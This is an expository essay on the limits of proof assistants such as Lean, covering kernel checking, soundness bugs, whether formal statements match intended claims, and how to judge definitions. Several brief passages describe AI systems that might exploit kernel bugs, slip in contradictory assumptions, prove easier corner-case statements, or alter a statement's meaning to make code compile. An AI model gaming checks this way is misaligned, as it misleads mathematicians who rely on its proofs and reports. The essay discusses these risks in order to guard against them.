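# Parts of mathematical research that proof assistants cannot verify

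## What does a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant is software in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks that each proof establishes its statement. Writing mathematics in such a language is called formalization. Coq, Isabelle and Mizar are proof assistants, but most mathematicians who use one use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Formalization would be hopeless if everyone had to start from nothing, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Lean's community library, Mathlib, as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, count 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in Mathlib, contributed by 772 people. Human experts review what is added to the library.

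A checked proof gives very strong assurance that a statement follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results it relies on. The check doesn't establish that the statement is the intended one, that the definitions are good, or that the result is important, new or understood by anybody.

### A theorem in three parts

The square of an odd number is odd. Here is that theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in a talk by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*:

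```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem square_of_odd_is_odd (n : Nat) :
    odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  simp [h, odd]
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  grind
```

The first two lines define `odd` for the lines that follow and contain no claims. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` marks something that can be true or false, and `∃` means "there exists". So a natural number n is odd when some natural number k satisfies n = 2k + 1.

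The formal statement runs from `theorem` to `:=`. The arrow means "implies", so the statement means that for every natural number n, if n is odd, then n times n is odd.

Everything after `by` is the proof. Its lines are tactics, instructions that each transform what remains to be shown. `intro` splits the assumption into a number k and the fact, named h, that n = 2k + 1. `simp` replaces n with 2k + 1 and unfolds the definition. `exists` supplies the number that the conclusion requires, and `grind` does the remaining algebra. On paper, the argument is one line: (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

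Mathematicians tend to use "theorem" for both a statement and its proof. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena project, stresses that the two are strictly separate in Lean. A false statement can be valid Lean code even though it cannot have a proof.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Tactics are programs that search for a proof. When the search succeeds, they produce a proof term, a complete and explicit object in Lean's basic language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the term, so nobody has to trust the tactics. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's official kernel at about 8,000 lines of code.

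Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type `Nat`. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by confirming that this object has the type its author says it has.

The statement `odd 3` means that some k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1, so a proof of it is a pair consisting of a number k and a proof that the equation holds for that k. If k is 1, the equation is 3 = 2 · 1 + 1, which simple calculation confirms. If k is 2, the equation becomes 3 = 5, which has no proof, so Lean rejects the attempt.

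Similarly, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof term for the theorem about squares is therefore a function that takes a natural number n and a pair (k, proof that n = 2k + 1), and returns the pair (2k² + 2k, proof that n · n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1). The kernel goes through this term piece by piece and confirms that each part has the type that the surrounding parts require. It checks longer proofs the same way.

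Lean checks a proof term the same way whether it was written by a person, generated by a tactic, or produced by an AI system after many failed attempts. Lean suits AI well because the search for a proof can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound.

Proofs also need starting points. Lean's logic has some built in, and ordinary mathematics adds three axioms, which Freer and Subramanian describe as follows:

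- *Propositional extensionality.* Two statements that imply each other count as equal, so that either can replace the other anywhere.
- *Quotient soundness.* Mathematicians often build new objects by lumping old ones together. One can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, with (a, b) standing for a − b, so that (5, 3) and (4, 2) should both give 2. The axiom guarantees that pairs lumped together do give the same integer.
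- *Choice.* From any type that has at least one member, one may take a member without specifying which. This allows proofs that something exists without an example of it.

A user can declare any further axiom, even the theorem to be proved. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can see whether a proof uses any beyond the standard three.

The kernel therefore checks only that the statement follows from the given definitions and axioms. Suppose the example's definition of `odd` had mistakenly omitted the "+ 1", so that `odd n` meant n = 2k for some k. The theorem's name and wording would stay the same, and the proof would go through with a slightly different number after `exists`. The kernel would accept it, because it uses the definition of `odd` and ignores the ordinary meaning of the name, but the proof would show that the square of an even number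 is even.

The conditional form can be useful in itself. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes sending a number theory journal a proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for a mistake but thought one very likely, and advised him to formalize the argument. He did so with AI coding agents, but could not complete one step until he stated, as an explicit hypothesis, a claim that his sixty pages had used without proving. The kernel then accepted the theorem in the form "if this claim holds, no such square exists". Formalization did not identify the gap as a careful reader would have, but it prevented him from using the claim without either proving it or explicitly assuming it.

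### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1 always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a kernel that a different programmer had written independently in a different programming language.

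According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the cause was a bug in how the kernel handled certain complicated definitions of new types. While building an internal helper type, the kernel dropped some components and so never checked them. A malformed component there was enough to prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers released a fix an hour later. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the week-old version that checked the disproof had an unrelated one, and the invalid proof happened to exploit both.

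How much assurance independent kernels give is disputed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson created Isabelle, which does not store the proof terms that such checkers need, and he conceded that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI specialized in cybersecurity, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Results since then have been mixed. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, describes two exploits that nanoda caught and another bogus proof that it accepted. Evidently, two programmers working from the same rules can make the same mistake, or different mistakes that a single proof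 can exploit together.

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is right. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean has come with a kernel called con-leche since October. Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean development organization. "Consistent" means that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is itself contradictory. Users must still place a little trust in Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. A translation of con-leche into another programming language, con-ron, guards against faults in the compiler.

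For ordinary mathematics, the remaining risk looks small. De Moura notes that the July bug could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would normally have caught the malformed component. An AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might look for such a route, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. More kernels and better-verified kernels can reduce this risk further, but they would not catch the author's omission of the "+ 1".

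### What remains to be judged

Fukui separates five jobs that journals used to leave to the same few referees: judging whether the arguments are free of gaps, whether the paper proves its stated result, whether the result is new and important, whether other mathematicians can read and use it, and, indirectly, who deserves credit, posts and prizes. He writes that a proof assistant does "exactly one of the five, and part of a second". It checks that the arguments are free of gaps, and it can confirm that the theorem proved is identical to a statement agreed beforehand. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended.

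Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics. No referee has read his paper, and he counts this as part of his argument. The five jobs are his own classification, but better-placed sources support his main division. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who has edited the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that a journal asks whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean does not address the second question. Lean will certify even a trivial fact, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. On the second of Fukui's jobs, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

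We can set credit aside here because it is a question about people. Fukui's third job combines two questions, whether a result is new and whether it is important, and a result can be either one without the other. His list also doesn't separately include the choice of definitions, and definitions can be poor even when they capture what their author meant. With these changes, there are five judgments, and even the theorem about odd squares requires all of them.

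Fidelity is agreement between the formal statement and the claim its author meant. Anyone who reads Lean can see that the example is roughly right. But `Nat` has no negative numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover −3, and a reader who took the title to mean all integers would expect a more general result.

The choice of definition is harder to settle. One could also call a number odd when 2 does not divide it, or when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. All three definitions agree on the natural numbers, and the kernel would accept any of them, but they can differ when extended to negative integers. Many programming languages give −3 a remainder of −1 on division by 2, so under that convention the third definition would not count −3 as odd. Which definition is best depends on what people will later want to do with it.

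Significance is how much a conjecture or theorem matters to mathematics. This theorem has little, since it is an exercise. Novelty is whether a result, or the idea behind it, is absent from earlier work. Euclid already proved in the *Elements* that the product of two odd numbers is odd, which includes the case of squares, but inspecting the proof term would not reveal this earlier proof.

Mathematical understanding means knowing why a result holds, and people show it by explaining the result and using its ideas elsewhere. Here, the reason is that when one multiplies out (2k + 1)², every term except the final 1 contains a factor of 2. The Lean proof records the outcome of that calculation in its `exists` line and leaves the rest to `grind`. A reader who did not know the algebra could run the file and see the kernel accept it without learning why the result holds.

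While people wrote the proofs, these judgments rarely needed separate attention, because whoever found a proof had usually chosen the question and understood the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. In response, Buzzard set out four tests that such code should pass before anyone relies on it. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of the conjecture one day after its release, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome what AI can now do but fear that a rush to formalize everything will probably cause lasting damage if people do it badly.

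## How do people know that a formal statement says what was meant?

Buzzard's post on Xena breaks the claim that a theorem "was checked in Lean" into four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes it without errors?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can answer the last three questions by running software. Answering the first requires someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics, because it involves comparing a formal statement with one in ordinary language.

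### What software can settle

Compiling a formal proof is mostly a matter of hardware. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the code, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code has over 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

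Code that compiles may still depend on an extra axiom, which `#print axioms` would reveal. It may also prove something other than what its title suggests, which a tool called comparator can check. Someone writes a challenge file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator compiles the submitted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no harm, and exports the proof term. It then runs the kernel on the export outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. According to Lean's reference manual, the result is meaningful only if the statement in the challenge file is correct. De Moura describes a single command that can expose kernel bugs by rechecking a whole project with the official kernel and four others.

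The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all of this in about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. This matters because altering a definition in Mathlib could change what the statement means without changing its wording.

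The first question took no longer to answer, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this statement, so the only remaining step was to confirm that the new theorem was identical to it. A public leaderboard for AI formalization on the Lean website splits the work the same way. New problem statements go through careful review, and comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

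### Statements that compile and are wrong

Here is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It is Buzzard's example with the letters changed:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", so this reads: for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Lean compiles it without complaint. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Excluding only the case where all three numbers are 0 would not help, since 1³ + 0³ = 1³. The repair is to require x and y to be positive:

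```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, x > 0 → y > 0 → n ≥ 3 →
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Lean would accept a disproof of the first version, and a careless reader could take that for a refutation of Fermat.

Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the proof assistant then accepts the proof. Suppose the author had accidentally assumed both n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2. No number satisfies both, so the theorem would be easy to prove but would apply to no numbers. Jason Rute, who opened the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), lists contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem among the simplest ways for an AI system to make a worthless proof look convincing.

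### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the missing condition in Fermat's theorem at a glance. Many statements in modern mathematics are much harder to read, because each term needs a definition that may depend on many others.

The Hodge conjecture is about which topological features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces of the same kind inside it. When Buzzard wrote in November, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Among other things, Mathlib lacked the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller space the feature it produces. Anyone checking whether the statement is right has to read those lines, which contain no proof of the conjecture.

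The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. It lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formally verified proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Buzzard counted around 5,600 crucial lines, which contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet have. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

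He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is less circular than it sounds, because if one of the definitions described the wrong group, a real sporadic group would be missing from the list, and Axiom could not have proved the list complete. But the proof does not rule out a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, which would make completeness easier to prove.

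### The Lean files in OpenAI's release

Sometimes the formal code does not state the paper's main theorem. This is true of around 38 (13 percent) of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code that Buzzard refers to. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself but which is not the conjecture. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His impression is that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete.

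Buzzard says that 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. His figure of 290 is only 40 percent of 722, but it is a number of theorems, not papers. The difference may arise because several papers can belong to one result, as OpenAI sorted its 722 manuscripts into 372 families of results. Buzzard does not give this explanation himself.

Two counts from the week of the release used a stricter test. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reported that Lean had checked the main result of 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, which is about 156 of the 372. The percentages differ because the first count divides by manuscripts and the second by results, though the amount of checked mathematics is roughly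 the same.

None of these figures measures whether the formal statements match the original problems, and Leech and his coauthors added that nobody had yet confirmed that they did. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not worked through his four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

### Junk values and the Riemann hypothesis

Experts can also get a short statement wrong by overlooking a detail. For example, 1/0 is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean sets it to 0, because a Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, and restricting division to nonzero denominators would make proofs cumbersome. Mathematicians who use proof assistants call this kind of arbitrary output a junk value. Junk values do not introduce contradictions, because theorems that need a nonzero denominator include that as an assumption.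 One can prove in Lean that x/x = 1 when x is not 0, but not for every x. But junk values can change the meaning of a statement if its author forgets about them.

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Exactly one complex-differentiable function extends this sum to all other complex numbers except 1, where ζ has no sensible value. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½.

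*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts a "somewhat embarrassing episode" involving the Riemann hypothesis. In the formal version that Loeffler first announced, the hypothesis was that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then s has real part ½. On paper, nobody needs to exclude s = 1, because zeta is undefined there. In Mathlib, however, junk values earlier in the construction had given zeta a value at 1 that nobody had chosen, and nobody knew what it was. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if this value happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially false.

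To find the value, one has to follow the construction. Mathlib starts from a function Λ₀ that is well behaved everywhere and then sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. At s = 1, the last term of the first formula is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0, so Λ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. In the second formula, π^(1/2) and Γ(1/2) are equal and cancel, so ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1 as well. After what they describe as a lengthy and delicate computation, Loeffler and Stoll found that this equals ½(γ − log 4π), where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The result is about −0.98.

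Since this is not 0, the early wording was equivalent to the real Riemann hypothesis, but only by luck. Fukui notes that the current statement explicitly excludes s = 1. Loeffler and Stoll took the episode as a warning that an AI system given a badly stated conjecture might prove or disprove a much easier claim by exploiting an uninteresting corner case, and that mathematicians might then believe it had settled the intended conjecture.

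### How often AI translations go wrong

The warning applies more widely now that AI systems write formal statements as well as proofs. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

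The most successful of the eight was an agent that combined GPT-5.2 with search tools and error messages from Lean. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 passed the faithfulness test. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 and, by majority, found a real mismatch in 54 and judged 13 faithful. At least 27 percent of the agent's compiling translations therefore differed in meaning from the textbook. Lean's error messages did the most to help the agent produce code that compiled, but an agent can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means, and nearly half of the additional compiling translations failed the faithfulness test.

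Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own when it had a single attempt and no tools. It rejected 54 translations from the two newer models, but an AI-run review classified only 4 of these as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it judged some of its own work. However, some of the evidence does not depend on its judgment. In nine cases, Lean proved two translations equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. The strongest models now seem to mistranslate textbook statements only rarely. Statements from current research are harder to translate, since many need definitions that Mathlib lacks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) calls trustworthy translation a major open problem and gives the example of an AI that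 writes "prime" where the original has "odd" and still produces code that compiles.

People do not always agree on whether a translation is faithful either. On a sample of 59 translations by another system, pairs of human reviewers agreed 76 to 91 percent of the time. In one case, the textbook stated that a function never sends two different inputs to the same output and that it respects multiplication. The Lean version stated only the first property, because in Mathlib the second comes with the function's type. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. Zhang and colleagues also flagged 18 of the 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context, and a faithful translation of a false statement is also false.

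### Checks that reduce the doubt

People can take less of a formal statement on trust by proving test lemmas, which are facts that should hold if a definition is right. For zeta, Mathlib has proofs of Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6 and of his formula for zeta as a product over the primes. Test lemmas can sometimes settle almost completely whether a definition is right. Two properties determine zeta everywhere except at 1: it equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1. A formal definition that provably has both properties is therefore correct at every point other than 1. The properties do not constrain its value at 1, which is where the early statement of the Riemann hypothesis was at risk.

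People can also check a formal statement by proving it equivalent to another formulation. According to Fukui, Sutherland used results by Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias, which others had formalized separately, to connect the newly proved hypothesis to inequalities that do not involve the zeros of zeta. Robin's inequality is that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n. A reader can judge whether the Lean version of this inequality is correct without trusting any definition of zeta.

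A proof that two formal statements are equivalent is not always available. When Loeffler and Stoll published their paper, Lean already had an older statement of the Riemann hypothesis, based on a related function, and they had not attempted to prove it equivalent to theirs. Zhang and colleagues ran an automated search for proofs of equivalence on 183 pairs of accepted translations, where both translations in a pair were of the same textbook statement. The search found proofs for 113 pairs and left the other 70 undecided. Even when two versions are proved equivalent, they may share the same misunderstanding.

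It also helps if someone other than the prover fixes the statement in advance. Google DeepMind asks contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, its collection of open problems stated in Lean, to link to the source of each conjecture, and it encourages corrections to wrong formalizations. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a smaller set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected by Thomas Bloom and also stated in Lean. Making a statement public gives others time to find its flaws, as Buzzard and Ellenberg did with the zeta function at 1, and prevents an author from adjusting the problem to fit the proof. Fukui argues that a formal statement deserves more scrutiny when authors choose it themselves.

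Registries work best for famous problems. In the discussion that Rute opened, Timothy Chow said he thought the ordinary theorems in a preprint were considerably harder to deal with than well-known conjectures. Even if the author is honest and helpful, an average referee will struggle to make sure that the theorem in Lean is the one in the paper. Registries also need their own definitions. Joseph Myers pointed out in the same discussion that *Formal Conjectures* had over 4,000 lines of supporting files that were not yet in Mathlib, and errors there could affect many problems at once.

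All of these methods assume that people have already decided what they mean. The first version of Fermat's theorem above is a mistake only because mathematicians agree that the theorem is about positive numbers. They do not agree on whether 0 is a natural number, so a textbook claim about "all natural numbers" may have no single faithful translation until someone decides which convention applies. Even when a formal statement matches its author's intention exactly, the author may have defined something useless.

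## What makes one definition better than another?

Lean accepts any definition whose terms are already defined and fit together in a way the types allow, even if nothing interesting satisfies it, or nothing at all. A mathematician can therefore build a theory on a poor definition, have Lean check every theorem in it, and learn almost nothing.

### A correct theory with almost nothing in it

A function f satisfies a Hölder condition with exponent α if there is a constant c such that

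|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · |x − y|^α

for all x and y. The condition limits how sharply f can change. With exponent 1, the output can change by at most c times as much as the input. Smaller exponents allow steeper functions, such as the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, which has exponent ½ even though its graph is vertical at 0. Analysts use these functions all the time.

When x and y are close together, a larger exponent makes the right-hand side smaller, so exponents above 1 look like a way to study especially smooth functions. *A Thesis to Forget* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, repeats a rumor from Robert Strichartz's textbook *The Way of Analysis* that a graduate student once wrote a thesis about such functions, and that a committee member then asked what the derivative of f is. Several commenters suspected the story was an urban legend, but its mathematics is correct.

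Take two points in an interval, a distance d apart, and cut the stretch between them into n equal steps. Each step has length d/n, so f changes by at most c · (d/n)^α over one step. Over all n steps it changes by at most

n · c · (d/n)^α = c · d^α / n^(α − 1)

Since α is greater than 1, this bound shrinks toward 0 as n grows. But the difference between the values of f at the two points does not depend on n, so it must be 0, which means that every function in the thesis is constant.

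The student's theorems could all have been true. The sum of two such functions is another one, and each function has derivatives of every order. Each also equals its own average over any part of the interval, trivially, because it is constant. Lean would verify all of this. The formal definition could also match exactly what the student had in mind, so this is not a failure of fidelity.

Libraries differ on whether to allow such exponents. Mathlib's *Hölder continuous functions* permits any nonnegative exponent. Pardillo Laursen, in *Holder_Continuous*, part of a library for Isabelle, requires the exponent to be above 0 and at most 1, so under that definition not even a constant function has exponent 2. Exponents above 1 are useless on an interval, but Mathlib's definition also covers functions on spaces with gaps, where they can be useful. On the whole numbers, for example, the function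 f(n) = n satisfies the condition with exponent 2, since |m − n| is never more than its own square. The proof above fails there because there are no points between consecutive whole numbers to step through.

### Two definitions of "prime"

Schools define a prime as a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A prime that divides a product must also divide at least one of the factors. The number 6 lacks this second property, because it divides 4 · 9 = 36 but divides neither 4 nor 9. Among the whole numbers greater than 1, the two properties hold for exactly the same numbers, so either could serve as the definition.

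In larger number systems they can differ. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, gives the example of the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Here 6 has two factorizations:

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

The norm of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so norms limit which factorizations are possible. The norms of 2, 3, 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 are 4, 9, 6 and 6. Only 1 and −1 have norm 1. They divide everything, so pulling them out does not count as factoring.

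If 2 had a nontrivial factorization, the norms of its two factors would multiply to 4 and neither would be 1, so both would be 2. But the norm a² + 5b² is never 2, because it is a perfect square when b is 0 and at least 5 otherwise. So 2 cannot be factored further, and it passes the school test for a prime.

The number 2 fails the other test because it divides 6, the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, but divides neither factor. If it divided either one, its norm would divide that factor's norm, but its norm is 4 and each factor's norm is 6.

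Algebraists now call a number irreducible if it cannot be factored further, and reserve "prime" for a number that divides a product only when it divides one of the factors. In this system 2 is irreducible but not prime. Both definitions compile in Lean and are in Mathlib. Mathlib's *Prime elements* notes that they are equivalent in some systems but not in general.

Mathematicians gave the name "prime" to the more useful property. The main reason to care about primes is that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. Suppose a number had two factorizations into irreducible numbers. If an irreducible p in the first factorization is also prime, it must divide one of the factors in the second. That factor is irreducible too, so it equals p, except perhaps for a factor such as −1. Canceling the pair and repeating the argument shows that the two factorizations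 are the same. Irreducibility alone is not enough for this argument, as the two factorizations of 6 show.

Number theorists restored unique factorization in systems like this one by factoring certain sets of numbers, called ideals, and the prime property carries over to them. Each number corresponds to the set of its multiples, but some ideals do not come from any single number. One of them is the set P of all a + b√−5 for which a + b is even. The coefficients of the product of a + b√−5 and c + d√−5 have an even sum exactly when (a + b)(c + d) is even, so a product lies in P only if one of its factors does. This is the prime property with "lies in P" in place of "is a multiple of p". In terms of ideals, 6 has the single factorization P · P · Q · R, where Q and R are two other prime ideals. Grouping the factors as (P · P)(Q · R) gives 2 · 3, and grouping them as (P · Q)(P · R) gives (1 + √−5)(1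 − √−5).

Tappenden thinks that the change in the definition of "prime" was an advance in knowledge, and that this matters more than whether mathematicians discovered what primes really are or just changed the meaning of a word. He compares the change with relativity, which replaced the formula ½mv² for kinetic energy even though physicists could once have called that formula true by definition.

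### What counts as a polyhedron?

Mathematicians learned which property of primes mattered from the larger number system. The history of Euler's formula for polyhedra was messier, because they kept changing the definition of a polyhedron to protect the formula. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) tells this history as a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real events in the footnotes.

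In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V vertices, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof of 1811 went roughly as follows:

1. Imagine the polyhedron as a hollow rubber surface. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes one face, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
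3. Remove triangles from the outside in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Again the total does not change.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought that this settled the matter. But others found solids for which the formula fails:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
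| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Kepler's "urchin", made of 12 five-pointed stars | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Simon Lhuilier got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals contained other crystals. Under the usual definition of a polyhedron, a solid bounded by flat faces, the hollow cube was a counterexample. Ernest de Jonquières later replied that it was two polyhedra, because a point cannot travel from the outer surface to the inner one. His argument does not exclude the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel published in 1832. To exclude them, August Möbius required that exactly two faces meet at every edge and that any two faces be connected by a route that avoids the vertices.

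The picture frame, also Lhuilier's, meets all these requirements. It consists of four pieces of wood with their ends cut diagonally, joined around a square hole. The front and back each have four outer corners and four inner ones, which makes 16 vertices. The front, back, outside and inside each have four faces, which makes 16 faces. Every face has four sides and every edge belongs to two faces, so there are 16 · 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Hence V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

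Someone now has to decide what a polyhedron is. If the frame is one, Euler's formula is false as stated. De Jonquières excluded the frame by adding a requirement about how planes cut through a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring" and notes that the new requirement also excludes some polyhedra that have no hole. In 1860 Richard Baltzer went further and proposed calling a solid a polyhedron only if it satisfies the formula. With that definition, Lean would accept a one-line proof of Euler's theorem, but the theorem would be worthless because it only repeats part of the definition.

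Asking what V − E + F measures proved more useful. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) works out the topology behind each of Lakatos's examples. A rubber cube inflates into a sphere, and a rubber picture frame inflates into a torus, the surface of a ring. For a closed surface with g holes through it, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame. The formula also covers the urchin if we count its surface as having four holes, so the supposed monsters became further cases of a better theorem.

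A proof assistant would have exposed the gap in Cauchy's proof, because he could not have completed his first step in Lean without assuming that the surface can be stretched flat. He could then have repaired the theorem by restricting the definition of "polyhedron" or by counting holes. Lean would have accepted either repair, so it would not have helped him choose between them.

Lakatos thought that mathematical concepts improve through this back-and-forth between proofs and counterexamples. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, agrees that Euler's formula picked out a class of polyhedra worth distinguishing, those that can be deformed into a sphere. However, it objects to his treating proofs and refutations as the way concepts improve. The two definitions of "prime" support the objection, since nobody had refuted a theorem about ordinary primes. Mathematicians learned which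 property mattered by moving to larger number systems.

### Fruitful and natural definitions

Tappenden observes that mathematicians often treat finding the right definition as a research goal in itself. He quotes Michael Spivak, who wrote in a textbook that Stokes' theorem, a central result of calculus, is trivial to prove because its terms are properly defined. A definition is fruitful in this sense when it allows easy proofs of results that have significant consequences. A consequence can be significant for various reasons, but Tappenden concentrates on consequences that help answer a "why" question mathematicians already have.

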